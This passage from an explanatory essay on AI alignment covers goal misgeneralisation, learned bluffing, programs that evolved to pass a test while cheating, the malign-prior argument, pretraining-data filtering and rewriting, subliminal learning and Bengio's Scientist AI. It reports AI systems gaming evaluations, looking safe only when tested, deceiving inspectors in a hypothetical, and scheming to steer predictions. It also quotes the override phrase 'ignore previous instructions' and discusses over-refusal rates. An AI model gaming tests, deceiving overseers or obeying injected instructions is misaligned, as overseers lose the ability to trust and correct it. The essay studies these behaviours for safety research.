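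Avoiding human models would also make it harder to supervise how a system reasons. Developers can reward an AI for its results alone, or they can also have people judge the steps it took. Those judgements contain a lot of information about the people who make them. Garrabrant's opponent in the debate guessed, with figures he admitted to making up, that these judgements might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold but add only about 1% in a marketing system, which has to understand customers anyway. Without such judgements, training could produce a way of reasoning that gets the right answers for reasons nobody understands.

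Garrabrant accepted that this danger is real and said he didn't know which danger was greater. His opponent thought ignorance would give reasonable protection while a system was only somewhat more capable than people. A far more capable system with its own goals would try to learn about the world outside its problems, and once it started, it could learn about people quickly. It might then turn against them before anyone noticed.

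### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also acquire a goal that nobody intended, even when its reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, without human data, to train an agent that earned a reward for reaching a coin. It learned to jump over obstacles and avoid monsters. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level.

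The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It was using its skills to pursue something other than the coin.

The training could not have ruled this out. Let R₁ be a reward for reaching the coin and R₂ a reward for reaching the end. On every training level,

R₁ = R₂,

so both goals would earn the same score however long the training lasted. This resembles the two lamps, whose records fit two different causal stories equally well. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels helped a good deal, but a developer has to notice the ambiguity first.

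In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents tended to collect far more than they could use. Collecting keys had only been useful for getting the reward, but it had apparently become a goal in itself.

These failures were harmless, and a video game character that ignores a coin isn't malicious, but the same kind of mistake could be more serious elsewhere. Suppose an agent learns to run a factory in a simulator where the pollution sensor never fails. Low pollution and low readings always go together in the simulator, so the agent might learn to aim for low readings rather than low pollution. In a real factory, it could get low readings by covering the sensor, which would poison the neighbours and deceive the inspectors.

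### Bluffing without a teacher

Deception can also be part of the best way to win. Poker programs learn to bluff through self-play, and a simple game shows why.

Alice and Bob each put £1 into the pot. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to beat Bob's or lose to it, and only she sees it. She can then bet £2. If she doesn't, whoever has the better card wins the pot. If she does, Bob can give up the pot or pay £2 to see her card.

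Suppose Alice bets only when she has the winning card. Bob soon learns to give up whenever she bets, so she collects the £2 pot half the time, an average of £1. If she also bets with half of her losing cards, one bet in three is a bluff. Bob's average gain from paying to see her card is then

(1/3 × £4) − (2/3 × £2) = £0,

so he can't do better by always paying or by always giving up. Alice now makes £1.50 on average, whatever Bob does. Bluffing is worth 50p a game to her.

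Pluribus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, learned six-player poker by playing against copies of itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. During practice it calculated how much better its other choices would have done, and made the better ones more likely. In Alice's game, a program like this would win nothing with a losing card if it didn't bet, but would win the pot if it bet and Bob gave up. It would therefore bluff more often until the copy playing Bob learned to call. Pluribus later beat leading professionals over 10,000 hands, and bluffed in some of them.

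Poker players agree to be bluffed, so Pluribus did nothing wrong by bluffing. But its training took only winnings into account, and would have produced the same behaviour if the other players had expected honesty. Any agent that negotiates for a reward and knows something the other side doesn't could discover that misleading the other side increases its reward.

Malicious behaviour can arise even without an opponent. The computer scientist Charles Ofria studied small programs that copied themselves, with occasional random changes, and competed for space in a computer. To prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested each changed program in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

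The programs got faster anyway. Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves. He then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. Some programs now used their faster method only part of the time, at random, so a program that used it half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Those that passed could copy themselves faster than their rivals.

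These programs had no human data, no model of Ofria and no intention of fooling him. His test deleted the programs that looked fast, which left the ones that were fast but didn't look it. Developers could similarly end up with AI systems that only look safe if they kept retraining them until they passed a safety test. Human text makes the problem worse because a model can learn from it what tests are and why people run them, but the problem can arise without it.

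The cause is harder to identify when a system has learned from both text and rewards. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This seems more like pursuing a score than acting like a villain from fiction. But those agents were also pretrained on human text, so we can't tell from this case whether agents trained without it would have done the same.

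### Strangers inside the ideal predictor

A system that only predicts, with no rewards and no human data, might seem safe from all of this. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that even the ideal predictor Solomonoff described could come under the influence of agents that nobody had put there. The argument is a strange one. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets it out more fully, in roughly these steps:

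1. Some of the short programs that the ideal predictor considers simulate whole universes. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes might be enough for the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading off predictions from some part of the grid.
2. The inhabitants of such a universe could work out that someone elsewhere might be using the ideal predictor, and that events in their own universe count as predictions.
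3. They could simulate the other world and control the part of the grid that supplies the predictions. As long as these were correct, their program would keep its weight while inaccurate programs lost theirs.
4. At an important moment, they could make a false prediction that led people in the other world to do what they wanted.

They might, for example, cause the predictor to recommend a computer program that they had designed to serve their own interests.

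This only works if the inhabitants' program is about as short as an honest one. An honest program must describe the laws of physics and then specify where in the universe the data come from. The ideal predictor has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer, or that its camera belongs to a robot on an inhabited planet, so an honest program needs extra bits to distinguish that location from others, such as the inside of a star. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains that the inhabitants' program can omit much of this information, because the inhabitants only simulate places where someone is making decisions.

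They could also ignore most of the worlds they might predict. Xu suggests they might care about only one universe in a million and one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on these would gain them a factor of a billion, the same advantage as making their program 30 bits shorter.

The ideal predictor is still guaranteed to make no more mistakes than there are bits in an honest program that describes the world. But that program could be millions of bits long, and the inhabitants might need only one mistake at the right time.

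Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then turns dishonest need not be longer than one that stays honest, because the change results from decisions the inhabitants make and doesn't have to be written into the program. Another objection is that different civilisations would want different things and cancel each other out. Xu thinks the simplest universe might outweigh all the others. Even a hundred equal rivals could each act dishonestly 1% of the time, which might be worthwhile if they had enough to gain.

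A more practical objection is that simulating other universes would use computing power the inhabitants might prefer to use for something else. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that the inhabitants would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it with less computing power than it takes to run it. A commenter replied that such gaps in computing power are very common, since there are nearly always faster and slower ways to solve the same problem.

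Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument and now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. But the argument relies on strong assumptions about the other universe, which must be simple, produce intelligent life early, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care about worlds they can never visit. He guesses that the ideal predictor "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure whether the question matters outside theory.

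No one can build the ideal predictor, so the question is whether something similar could happen in a system people can build. One of Wyeth's readers suggested limiting the length and running time of the programs, which keeps a version of the guarantee. Another answered that this would probably exclude any full simulation of our own universe too, because it would take too long to run. The search would then have to find a faster way to predict, and a good enough predictor might have goals of its own and could predict accurately for as long as it chose before using its influence.

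This last possibility is more relevant to Scientist AI than the distant civilisations are. If its prior gave weight to hypotheses with scheming agents in them, a network that was honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense would faithfully reproduce those agents' influence. Limiting the prior to theories that scientists could read and check would probably reduce the danger, though it might also exclude some true theories. There is no experimental evidence of either problem in a trained network, but the argument shows that clean data and accurate predictions don't guarantee safety.

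### What else is in the text

Human writing depicts malicious behaviour, but it also explains why people object to it. To predict laws, apologies, complaints and advice columns well, a model has to learn what people mean by a promise or an injury. Tice and colleagues got an older language model to choose misaligned answers less often just by telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. That instruction would not work on a model trained without human data, because it would never have learned what those words mean.

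A system that lacks information about what hurts people could do great harm without malice. Suppose an AI controls a dam, and its designers reward it for protecting the turbines. In a storm, it might release the water into a valley full of houses. A language model would probably have learned that people live in houses and drown in floods. The system at the dam would have this information only if its designers had included it in its training or reward.

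The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this problem will become more important if Silver and Sutton are right that powerful AI will learn mainly by reinforcement learning, in a way closer to MuZero than to language models. He agrees with that prediction in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), but strongly disagrees that they know how to make such a system care about people or follow their instructions. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects systems that exploit badly chosen rewards to return as a serious problem, because developers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. Such a function rewards exactly what its code measures, without the common sense that a language model can apply to an instruction.

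Silver and Sutton discuss safety in "The Era of Experience". They suggest that a user could ask an agent to improve their fitness, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. If the agent pursued the wrong thing, the system could change the reward in response to signs of human concern or distress. They also expect slow real-world processes to limit how fast an agent can improve. A new drug, for example, still has to go through trials.

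These proposals would help with mistakes that people can see and correct in time. They are less convincing as a safeguard against an agent that learns to influence how people correct it. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's heart rate could recommend a sedative instead of exercise. If complaints reduced its reward, it would also be rewarded for making the user less likely to complain, just as Ofria's test favoured programs that looked slow. Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting on their own for long periods will give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret.

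Their remedy also brings human data back into the training. An agent has to recognise distress before it can respond to it, and a user who says "I'm fine" may be distressed. The agent could learn this from users' reactions over months or years, or from the many novels in which a character says it without meaning it.

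## Can the malicious characters be taken out of the text?

A developer who wants a model to understand promises and injuries, but not to play swindlers, could still train it on human text but change what that text contains. Researchers have tried deleting the harmful parts, rewriting them, adding text about good characters, and using only books and newspapers published before anyone worried about AI.

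### Making a model ignorant of a subject

Filtering works well when the target is a narrow body of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on dangerous biology. More than nine in ten documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, and they go straight into the training data. A small network, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell dangerous biology from harmless biology, then classifies the rest. Because most documents never reach the second stage, it used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted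 every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects, such as law, history and physical common sense, didn't noticeably drop. Further training on the forbidden subject usually undoes safeguards that developers add after pretraining within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens.

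Filtering had one large limitation, because a filtered model given a passage containing the answer could use it much as the unfiltered model did. An agent that can search the web will often find such a passage, so filtering protects best against requests for information that is hard to look up.

### Making a model ignorant of malice

Filtering works for precise knowledge but seems to fail for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such tendencies, malice included, don't come from a few thousand specialist papers. A model that has never read how to grow a certain virus can't easily work it out, but it can learn the general idea of malice from villains in plays, court reports, histories of Rome or letters of complaint.

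Malicious characters are hard to remove because they appear in so many documents. Suppose that 25 million documents in a collection of 500 million portray someone behaving maliciously. A filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 250,000, and Betley's group needed only 6,000 examples of insecure code to bring out a malicious character that a model had already learned.

Characters also leave traces in text that no filter would flag. In another experiment from Betley's group, models fine-tuned on old-fashioned names for birds sometimes wrote as if they lived in an earlier century. Many other harmless-looking documents could suggest a whole character in the same way.

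Another objection is that a model may need to read about wrongdoing in order to recognise it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. After the same safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained them a little further on school mathematics problems, which often weakens a model's refusals, and tested them again. The model pretrained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on text with a score of 0.

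Maini and colleagues conclude that a model with no experience of unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but they also warn that training on only the safest text loses factual coverage, so the model may have been worse in other ways too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a model's safety and sometimes reduces it.

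The test also measures compliance with harmful requests, which isn't the same as malice. A model may comply because it is naive, so this experiment can't show whether filtering made it any less inclined to scheme. Naivety would still be a serious fault in a system that checks other AI agents.

### Rewriting the harmful parts

Maini and colleagues got better results by changing the harmful text than by deleting it. They used a language model, Llama 3.1, to produce three kinds of replacement:

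- For moderately harmful text, it wrote new versions that keep the facts and explain what is wrong. One original is a web page offering a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child who has seen the postcard asks a parent what is happening in the picture.
- For the most harmful text, it wrote conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person politely refuses and gives the reason.
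- It then turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson, like ones a school might put on its website.

The researchers also inserted a warning marker into harmful passages. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure can evaluate several continuations at once and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the extra mathematics training.

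| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | About 8% |

The timing of the markers mattered a good deal. When they were introduced only after pretraining, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests.

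These models may have become safer partly by refusing more harmless requests that sound harmful. In a later comparison by another group, the finished model, SafeLM, refused 33% of such requests. Further training on different conversations halved that figure, but the model then complied with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem in their own test of 300 harmless requests, so the rate of mistaken refusals depends on which requests are tested.

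### Raising a model

A more radical proposal is to rewrite all the training text. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary pretraining makes a model a mixture of all the authors it has read, and that developers add values only at the end and only superficially. The paper proposes turning the whole training collection into the experiences of a single narrator. For example, the model would read *Moby Dick* through an account by someone who is reading it today and quotes it as they go. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also teaches the narrator to look after the trees. The material would progress from simple to difficult, so that the narrator learned what honesty means long before reading about corruption, and met hard ethical dilemmas last.

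Aydin and colleagues accept that this would have drawbacks. Someone would have to choose the values before training began. Companies might not want a model that can't easily switch to a different role. Only existing language models could rewrite so much text, and they have the weakness the proposal is meant to fix. Aydin and colleagues reply that such a model misbehaves mainly when someone manipulates it, and nobody would be manipulating it while it rewrote the text.

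The proposal included no experiment, and it fits badly with Scientist AI. A collection of text narrated by one person would teach a model to have a self with a history and values, but Bengio and colleagues want a system that explains what people do without taking on an identity itself.

### A commentator in the margins

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested an easier version of the idea. They left the malicious characters in the text and added a commentator to discuss them.

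The researchers started with about 500 million documents and used Maini's classifier to find the harmful ones, which contained 5.5% of the text. They added an equal amount of harmless text chosen at random. A language model then read the beginning of each selected document, along with a list of values that the researchers call a constitution, and wrote a first-person comment of about 50 tokens. In a comment on a page of racist jokes, the model might explain what is wrong with them and cite the constitution's article on dignity. The researchers inserted each comment at a random point in its document, preceded by a marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies in conversation. The comments added only about half a percent to the training text.

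They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the original text, one was not trained on the harmful documents, and the others had comments throughout pretraining, only near the end, or both. Every model then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written in the commentator's style.

One test used two-option dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The model with comments throughout training chose the misaligned option 18 percentage points less often than the model with ordinary text. Across the dilemmas, its choices gave the most weight to truthfulness and justice, while those of the models without early comments favoured learning and creativity. Adding comments only near the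 end of pretraining made no such difference, but did make the model better at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick it into helping with something harmful.

The effect was much larger in the bigger experiment. In the smaller one, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage on the dilemmas was only about 2 points. The increase is encouraging for using the method on leading models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The scores also come from the probabilities the models gave to each option, because the models often hedged or refused when asked to write an answer. The scores are therefore no better a guide to behaviour than other multiple-choice tests.

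In smaller experiments, comments written in the third person did little to make the model follow the constitution. Comments on harmful documents also did little if the model read the documents without being trained to predict them. This second result is a problem for anyone who wants to remove the malicious characters, because it suggests that a model learns the commentator's values better when it also learns to continue the text being criticised.

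The assistant also has to take on the commentator's character during post-training, which Minder and colleagues call *persona binding*. When they used ordinary conversations instead of ones in the commentator's style, most of the special advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. To test whether the values came from pretraining, they removed every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with comments still cited those articles about a fifth as often as before, while the model without comments never did.

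Post-training can connect the assistant to a good character, but further training can weaken that connection. After the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry-teaching examples, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples prevented the increase. The commented models kept their lead on the dilemmas even without those examples. Nobody has yet tested whether the good character would survive the long reinforcement learning that leading models go through. If it didn't, all the other characters in the text would still be available to the model.

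### Could good examples backfire?

Tice and colleagues also added text, in their case artificial documents about AIs that behave well, which did more than filtering to reduce misaligned answers. An online essay, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that this could go wrong with more capable models. Its author calls the idea speculative and sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from. They could recognise the artificial documents as fabrications, because nothing else in the training data refers to the events and articles in them.
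2. A model that knew enough about its own situation could conclude that its developers had tried to give it a false picture of the world because they didn't trust it.
3. Human fiction has a familiar character for this position, the child whose parents lied about the world outside and who rebels on finding out. *The Matrix* has a similar plot.
4. The model might adopt that character because it fits the facts, and then deceive the people who trained it.

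The essay instead recommends honest training data, such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which describes the principles Claude should follow without trying to change its beliefs about the world.

One reader replied that there was no evidence for any of this. The reader argued that if training can cause resentment at all, a model with no particular character is more likely to resent being made good later than a model with a good character is to resent how it was given that character. Developers could also tell the model that the stories are artificial and explain their purpose. The reader cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues in which the reliability of a document's source hardly affected whether a model absorbed its contents.

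The author welcomed the suggestion to tell the model, but noted that the same study found planted beliefs brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world. The study also used about 20 million tokens, while the experiment on alignment pretraining used 11 billion.

Another reader doubted that the model would ever be in a position to object. The reader argued that during pretraining it has no settled character and little awareness of its situation. Afterwards it would have to remember particular documents in detail, and it would have no reason to single these out, since developers use artificial text for many purposes. The author answered that stories about trustworthy AIs make claims about the world, unlike artificial mathematics problems.

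*Deep Ignorance* gives a small piece of evidence that planted documents don't always work as intended. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on dangerous biology so that they were wrong, then added them to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on questions about the real biology. This is very different from rebellion, though. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough about the field to exploit clues in the questions, and that the papers didn't instill a coherent false belief because they were written separately.

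The essay's argument is strongest against documents that report invented events as fact. It applies less to Minder's comments, which express opinions about real documents and can be sincere. In either case, the rebellious child in the third step is a character from human fiction, so a model could play it only because the rest of the text had been left in.

### Text from before AI

A developer who worries mainly about stories of evil machines could use text written before such stories were common. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Its 260 billion training tokens come from books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court judgments, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study of such models as tools for research on the human mind. Nearly all of this text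 existed only on paper. Talkie's developers used older programs to turn the scans into text because newer ones based on language models sometimes insert modern facts.

There are several other models of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and also lists the Ranke-4B family.

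| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Between 1913 and 1946, depending on the version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |

These models can do a fair amount. Luo and colleagues report reasonable performance on tests of language understanding, and a version of talkie trained to follow instructions using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias can hold a conversation. Short descriptions of later events are increasingly hard for talkie to predict, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, as one would expect if it had learned nothing about them. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

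But even talkie's conversation has a modern influence. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's download page, explains that its developers improved its replies by reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. Talkie could have learned something about how a present-day AI assistant behaves from that judge's preferences, without reading about one. TypewriterLM's developers were stricter and limited the replies in its training to words found in the historical sources.

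The old text also contains some dangerous machines. A 1913 cut-off excludes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot" and ends with artificial workers wiping out almost all of humanity. But it doesn't exclude *Frankenstein* or Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines for fear that the machines will one day rule them.

Human villains are even harder to avoid by using old text. A developer who chose it to exclude HAL 9000 would still include many characters who shouldn't be given control of a company's computers. Iago, Dracula and Professor Moriarty were all in print by 1900, and newspapers covered Charles Ponzi's original swindle in 1920. Respectable people of the period also argued for eugenics in scientific journals and for empire in the leading newspapers. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*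 compares using the model to a conversation with an educated gentleman who is "amazingly well-read, and yet full of bad ideas".

A model trained only on old text also makes a poor assistant in modern science or a modern office. Talkie has no information about the structure of DNA, the transistor, or emails to a payroll department.

Talkie may be more useful for finding the source of malicious behaviour. Its developers have trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computation. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same bad medical advice and compare the results. If talkie became broadly malicious as readily as its twin, stories about AI could hardly be the main cause.

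### Text written by other models

Developers could also have a language model write the training data instead of using the original authors' text. Such *model-written data* still derives from human data, because the model that writes it learned from people, including villains. If that model produces a cruel remark once in 10,000 replies, a student model that imitates it perfectly will do the same. Developers can delete the cruel remarks before training the student, which is one reason to use model-written data, but some traits may still pass to the student through text that looks innocent.

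Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it. It has four steps:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
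3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat as its favourite animal, even though a person reading the lists would find no mention of cats. One proposed explanation is that a model's preferences are linked to its choice of numbers, so making it more likely to write "owl" also makes it slightly more likely to write "087". A student that learns to favour the same numbers as the teacher may also pick up the teacher's favourite animal.

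If a fondness for cats can pass through a list of numbers, a developer might worry that malice could as well. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on some narrow conditions, at least in models that anyone can download. One is the method of fine-tuning. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each of the model's large tables of numbers W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

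W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose size depends on the rank r. A W₀ with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns would contain 16 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 would have only 64,000 to adjust.

Subliminal learning was strongest when the correction was medium-sized. In the Chinese model Qwen, a student trained on the output of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned them in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the model's weights instead. A student with a medium-sized correction seems to reproduce the teacher's numbers by acquiring its preference, while one with more freedom to change can learn the numbers directly.

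For the effect to appear, the student also had to be tested in much the same setting as it was trained in. One student was trained with an opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with that instruction, but in fewer than 1% when the instruction called it Qwen. Much of the effect was therefore a learned response to the name.

Some models, such as Llama 3.1, didn't show the effect. The experiments were also about favourite animals, trees and bands, not malice. However, Cloud and colleagues got strong and consistent results with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief's explanation may not cover those results.

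Developers who pretrain a new model on rewritten text train all of its parameters from random values, so they are closer to the case in which the effect vanished. But rewriting text gives the writing model far more scope than generating a list of numbers does. The conversation Llama composed about the lynching postcard reflects judgements about what a kind parent would say and what to leave out, and a student model can learn those judgements in the ordinary way, by training on the text.

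## Can a model learn from what people say without learning to speak as they do?

Filtering, rewriting and adding comments all change the text, but the model still learns to predict how the text continues. Scientist AI would instead keep the human text, including its villains, and train the model to estimate whether what people say is true and what led them to say it. The dilemma assumes that a model trained on human text learns to imitate the people who wrote it, so it might not apply to a model that learned something else from the same text.

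### From fine-tuning to training from scratch

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues split their plan in two because nobody knows how soon AI agents will become dangerous. The short-term part is a guardrail, a system that estimates how badly things could go if an AI carried out a user's request. They would make it by fine-tuning an existing leading model to generate hypotheses that explain what might happen. The critic who posed the dilemma liked this idea, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because a fine-tuned guardrail starts with all the characters its original model learned.

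The long-term part is to train a new system from scratch, which they expect will avoid both the dangers of reinforcement learning and the tendency to imitate people. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio introduced a "truthification pipeline", which marks the training data so that verified facts look different from people's claims. In an interview recorded in April for 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2026), Bengio said that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

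In July 2026, LawZero released the details in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio and colleagues rule out starting from a pretrained language model, but they say experiments that start from one could still provide evidence about whether their method makes a model safer and more accurate.

### Recording who said what

The design's central network, the *predictor*, assigns probabilities to statements that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is such a statement, although nobody can be sure yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color", which expresses a taste, are not. Naming the speaker solves this, because it is either true or false that a particular person said those words.

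A converter would turn all the training data into statements of this kind:

| Material | Record |
|---|---|
| A direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem | A fact |
| A Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards | The society made this claim in 2025 |
| An article proposing a scientific theory | These scientists proposed this theory on this date |
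| A greeting or a statement of taste | This person said these words |

Every record except the first is a *communication act*, which states that a certain source said a certain thing and gives details such as where and when. The converter would turn most text into communication acts, because it would treat a statement as a fact only if it came from a measurement, a computation or a proof. A system that follows Bayes' rule needs true records to learn from, and it is true that the society said the Earth is accelerating upwards, even though the Earth isn't.

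This might also help defend AI agents against a common attack, in which someone hides an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" in a web page. Scientist AI would receive only a record that the page contained those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection, but leave a full analysis for later.

Outside science and mathematics, few statements would appear as recorded facts, so the predictor would get little training in estimating whether they are true. A second network, the *Explainer*, therefore proposes statements that might explain each record. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. It can also propose other explanations, such as that the writer was joking or had something to sell. The predictor estimates the probability of each possibility, and training adjusts these estimates so that together they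 account for the records as well as possible. The truth of the claim is then a *hidden variable*, which the predictor must infer because no record states it.

### The probability that it's true and the probability that someone says it

Suppose the claim is that a factory is polluting a river, and its prior probability is 0.5. The sources are people who live nearby. Each of them would make the accusation with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, since some of them dislike the factory anyway. After one resident makes it, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of

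(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

A second resident independently makes the same accusation, and the posterior rises to

(0.67 × 0.8) / (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.4) = 0.8.

The probability that a third resident will make it too is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

A language model trained on the residents' letters learns the last figure, 0.72, because its task is to predict what residents write. Scientist AI's task is to estimate the probability that the factory is polluting the river, which is 0.8.

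These two figures are close, but others can be far apart:

| What the residents have said | Probability that the factory pollutes | Probability that the next resident says so |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken yet | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Two out of two accused it | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ten out of ten accused it | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| None out of five accused it | 0.004 | 0.40 |

In the last case, a perfect imitator of the residents would still accuse the factory four times in ten, although the evidence strongly suggests that the factory is innocent. It would be predicting the residents correctly, because they often make this accusation when it is false. Bengio and colleagues described this problem in 2025 when they wrote that telling a language model to make only true statements doesn't guarantee that it will. People given that instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, and the model learned from people.

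The calculation depends on the residents reporting independently. If the second had only repeated what the first said, the posterior should have stayed at 0.67. The details attached to each communication act can help the predictor detect such repetition, for example when one letter appeared a day after the other and used the same phrases.

### What makes the hidden variable mean "true"?

The predictor could also learn the hidden variable the wrong way round. Suppose it assumed that residents make the accusation with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. After two accusations, it would put the probability of pollution at only 0.2. But it would still expect a third accusation with probability

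0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The correct predictor and the reversed one would make identical forecasts about every possible series of letters, so no one could tell from the letters alone which had learned what "polluting" means.

Bengio and colleagues expect other records to rule out the reversed predictor, an effect they call *semantic anchoring*. The same words also appear in translations, contradictions, scientific measurements and the statements of people in other places. If instruments find waste in other rivers, and people living beside those rivers complain more than people living beside clean ones, the reversed predictor would need a special exception for this town. That exception would make it a longer theory, and the prior favours shorter ones.

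This argument is persuasive for claims about rivers, which people can test, but less persuasive for claims that no instrument can check, such as whether a company meant to mislead its customers. The hidden variable might then represent something close to the truth rather than the truth itself, such as what well-informed people would say. This is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In his talk, Bengio accepts that his approach doesn't fully solve this problem, but argues that the system won't lie, though it may withhold some of its knowledge.

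The 2026 paper assumes that the hidden variables will acquire their intended meanings. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this with pairs of questions, one about whether a claim is true and the other whether someone made it. A good predictor should distinguish between the two, and its answers shouldn't change when the researchers rephrase or translate the questions.

### Forecasts with no stake in the outcome

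An accurate forecaster can still do harm if its forecasts affect what happens. Suppose the customers of a shaky bank act on a predictor's published forecasts. If the predictor gives the bank less than a 50% chance of failing, they leave their money there, and the chance of failure is 5%. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance is 95%. A forecast of either 5% or 95% would therefore be correct. A predictor rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to make the world easier to predict, and its reward would not depend on whether the bank survived.

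Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. Each round of training uses a fixed collection of records. Developers may not reward the predictor for what its answers cause, or choose between two versions of it based on which does better after release. They may add later events to the records for a new round, just like any other observations.

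The predictor does learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, although it can't always learn causes from observation alone. For the bank, it would look for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(failure | do(forecast = q)),

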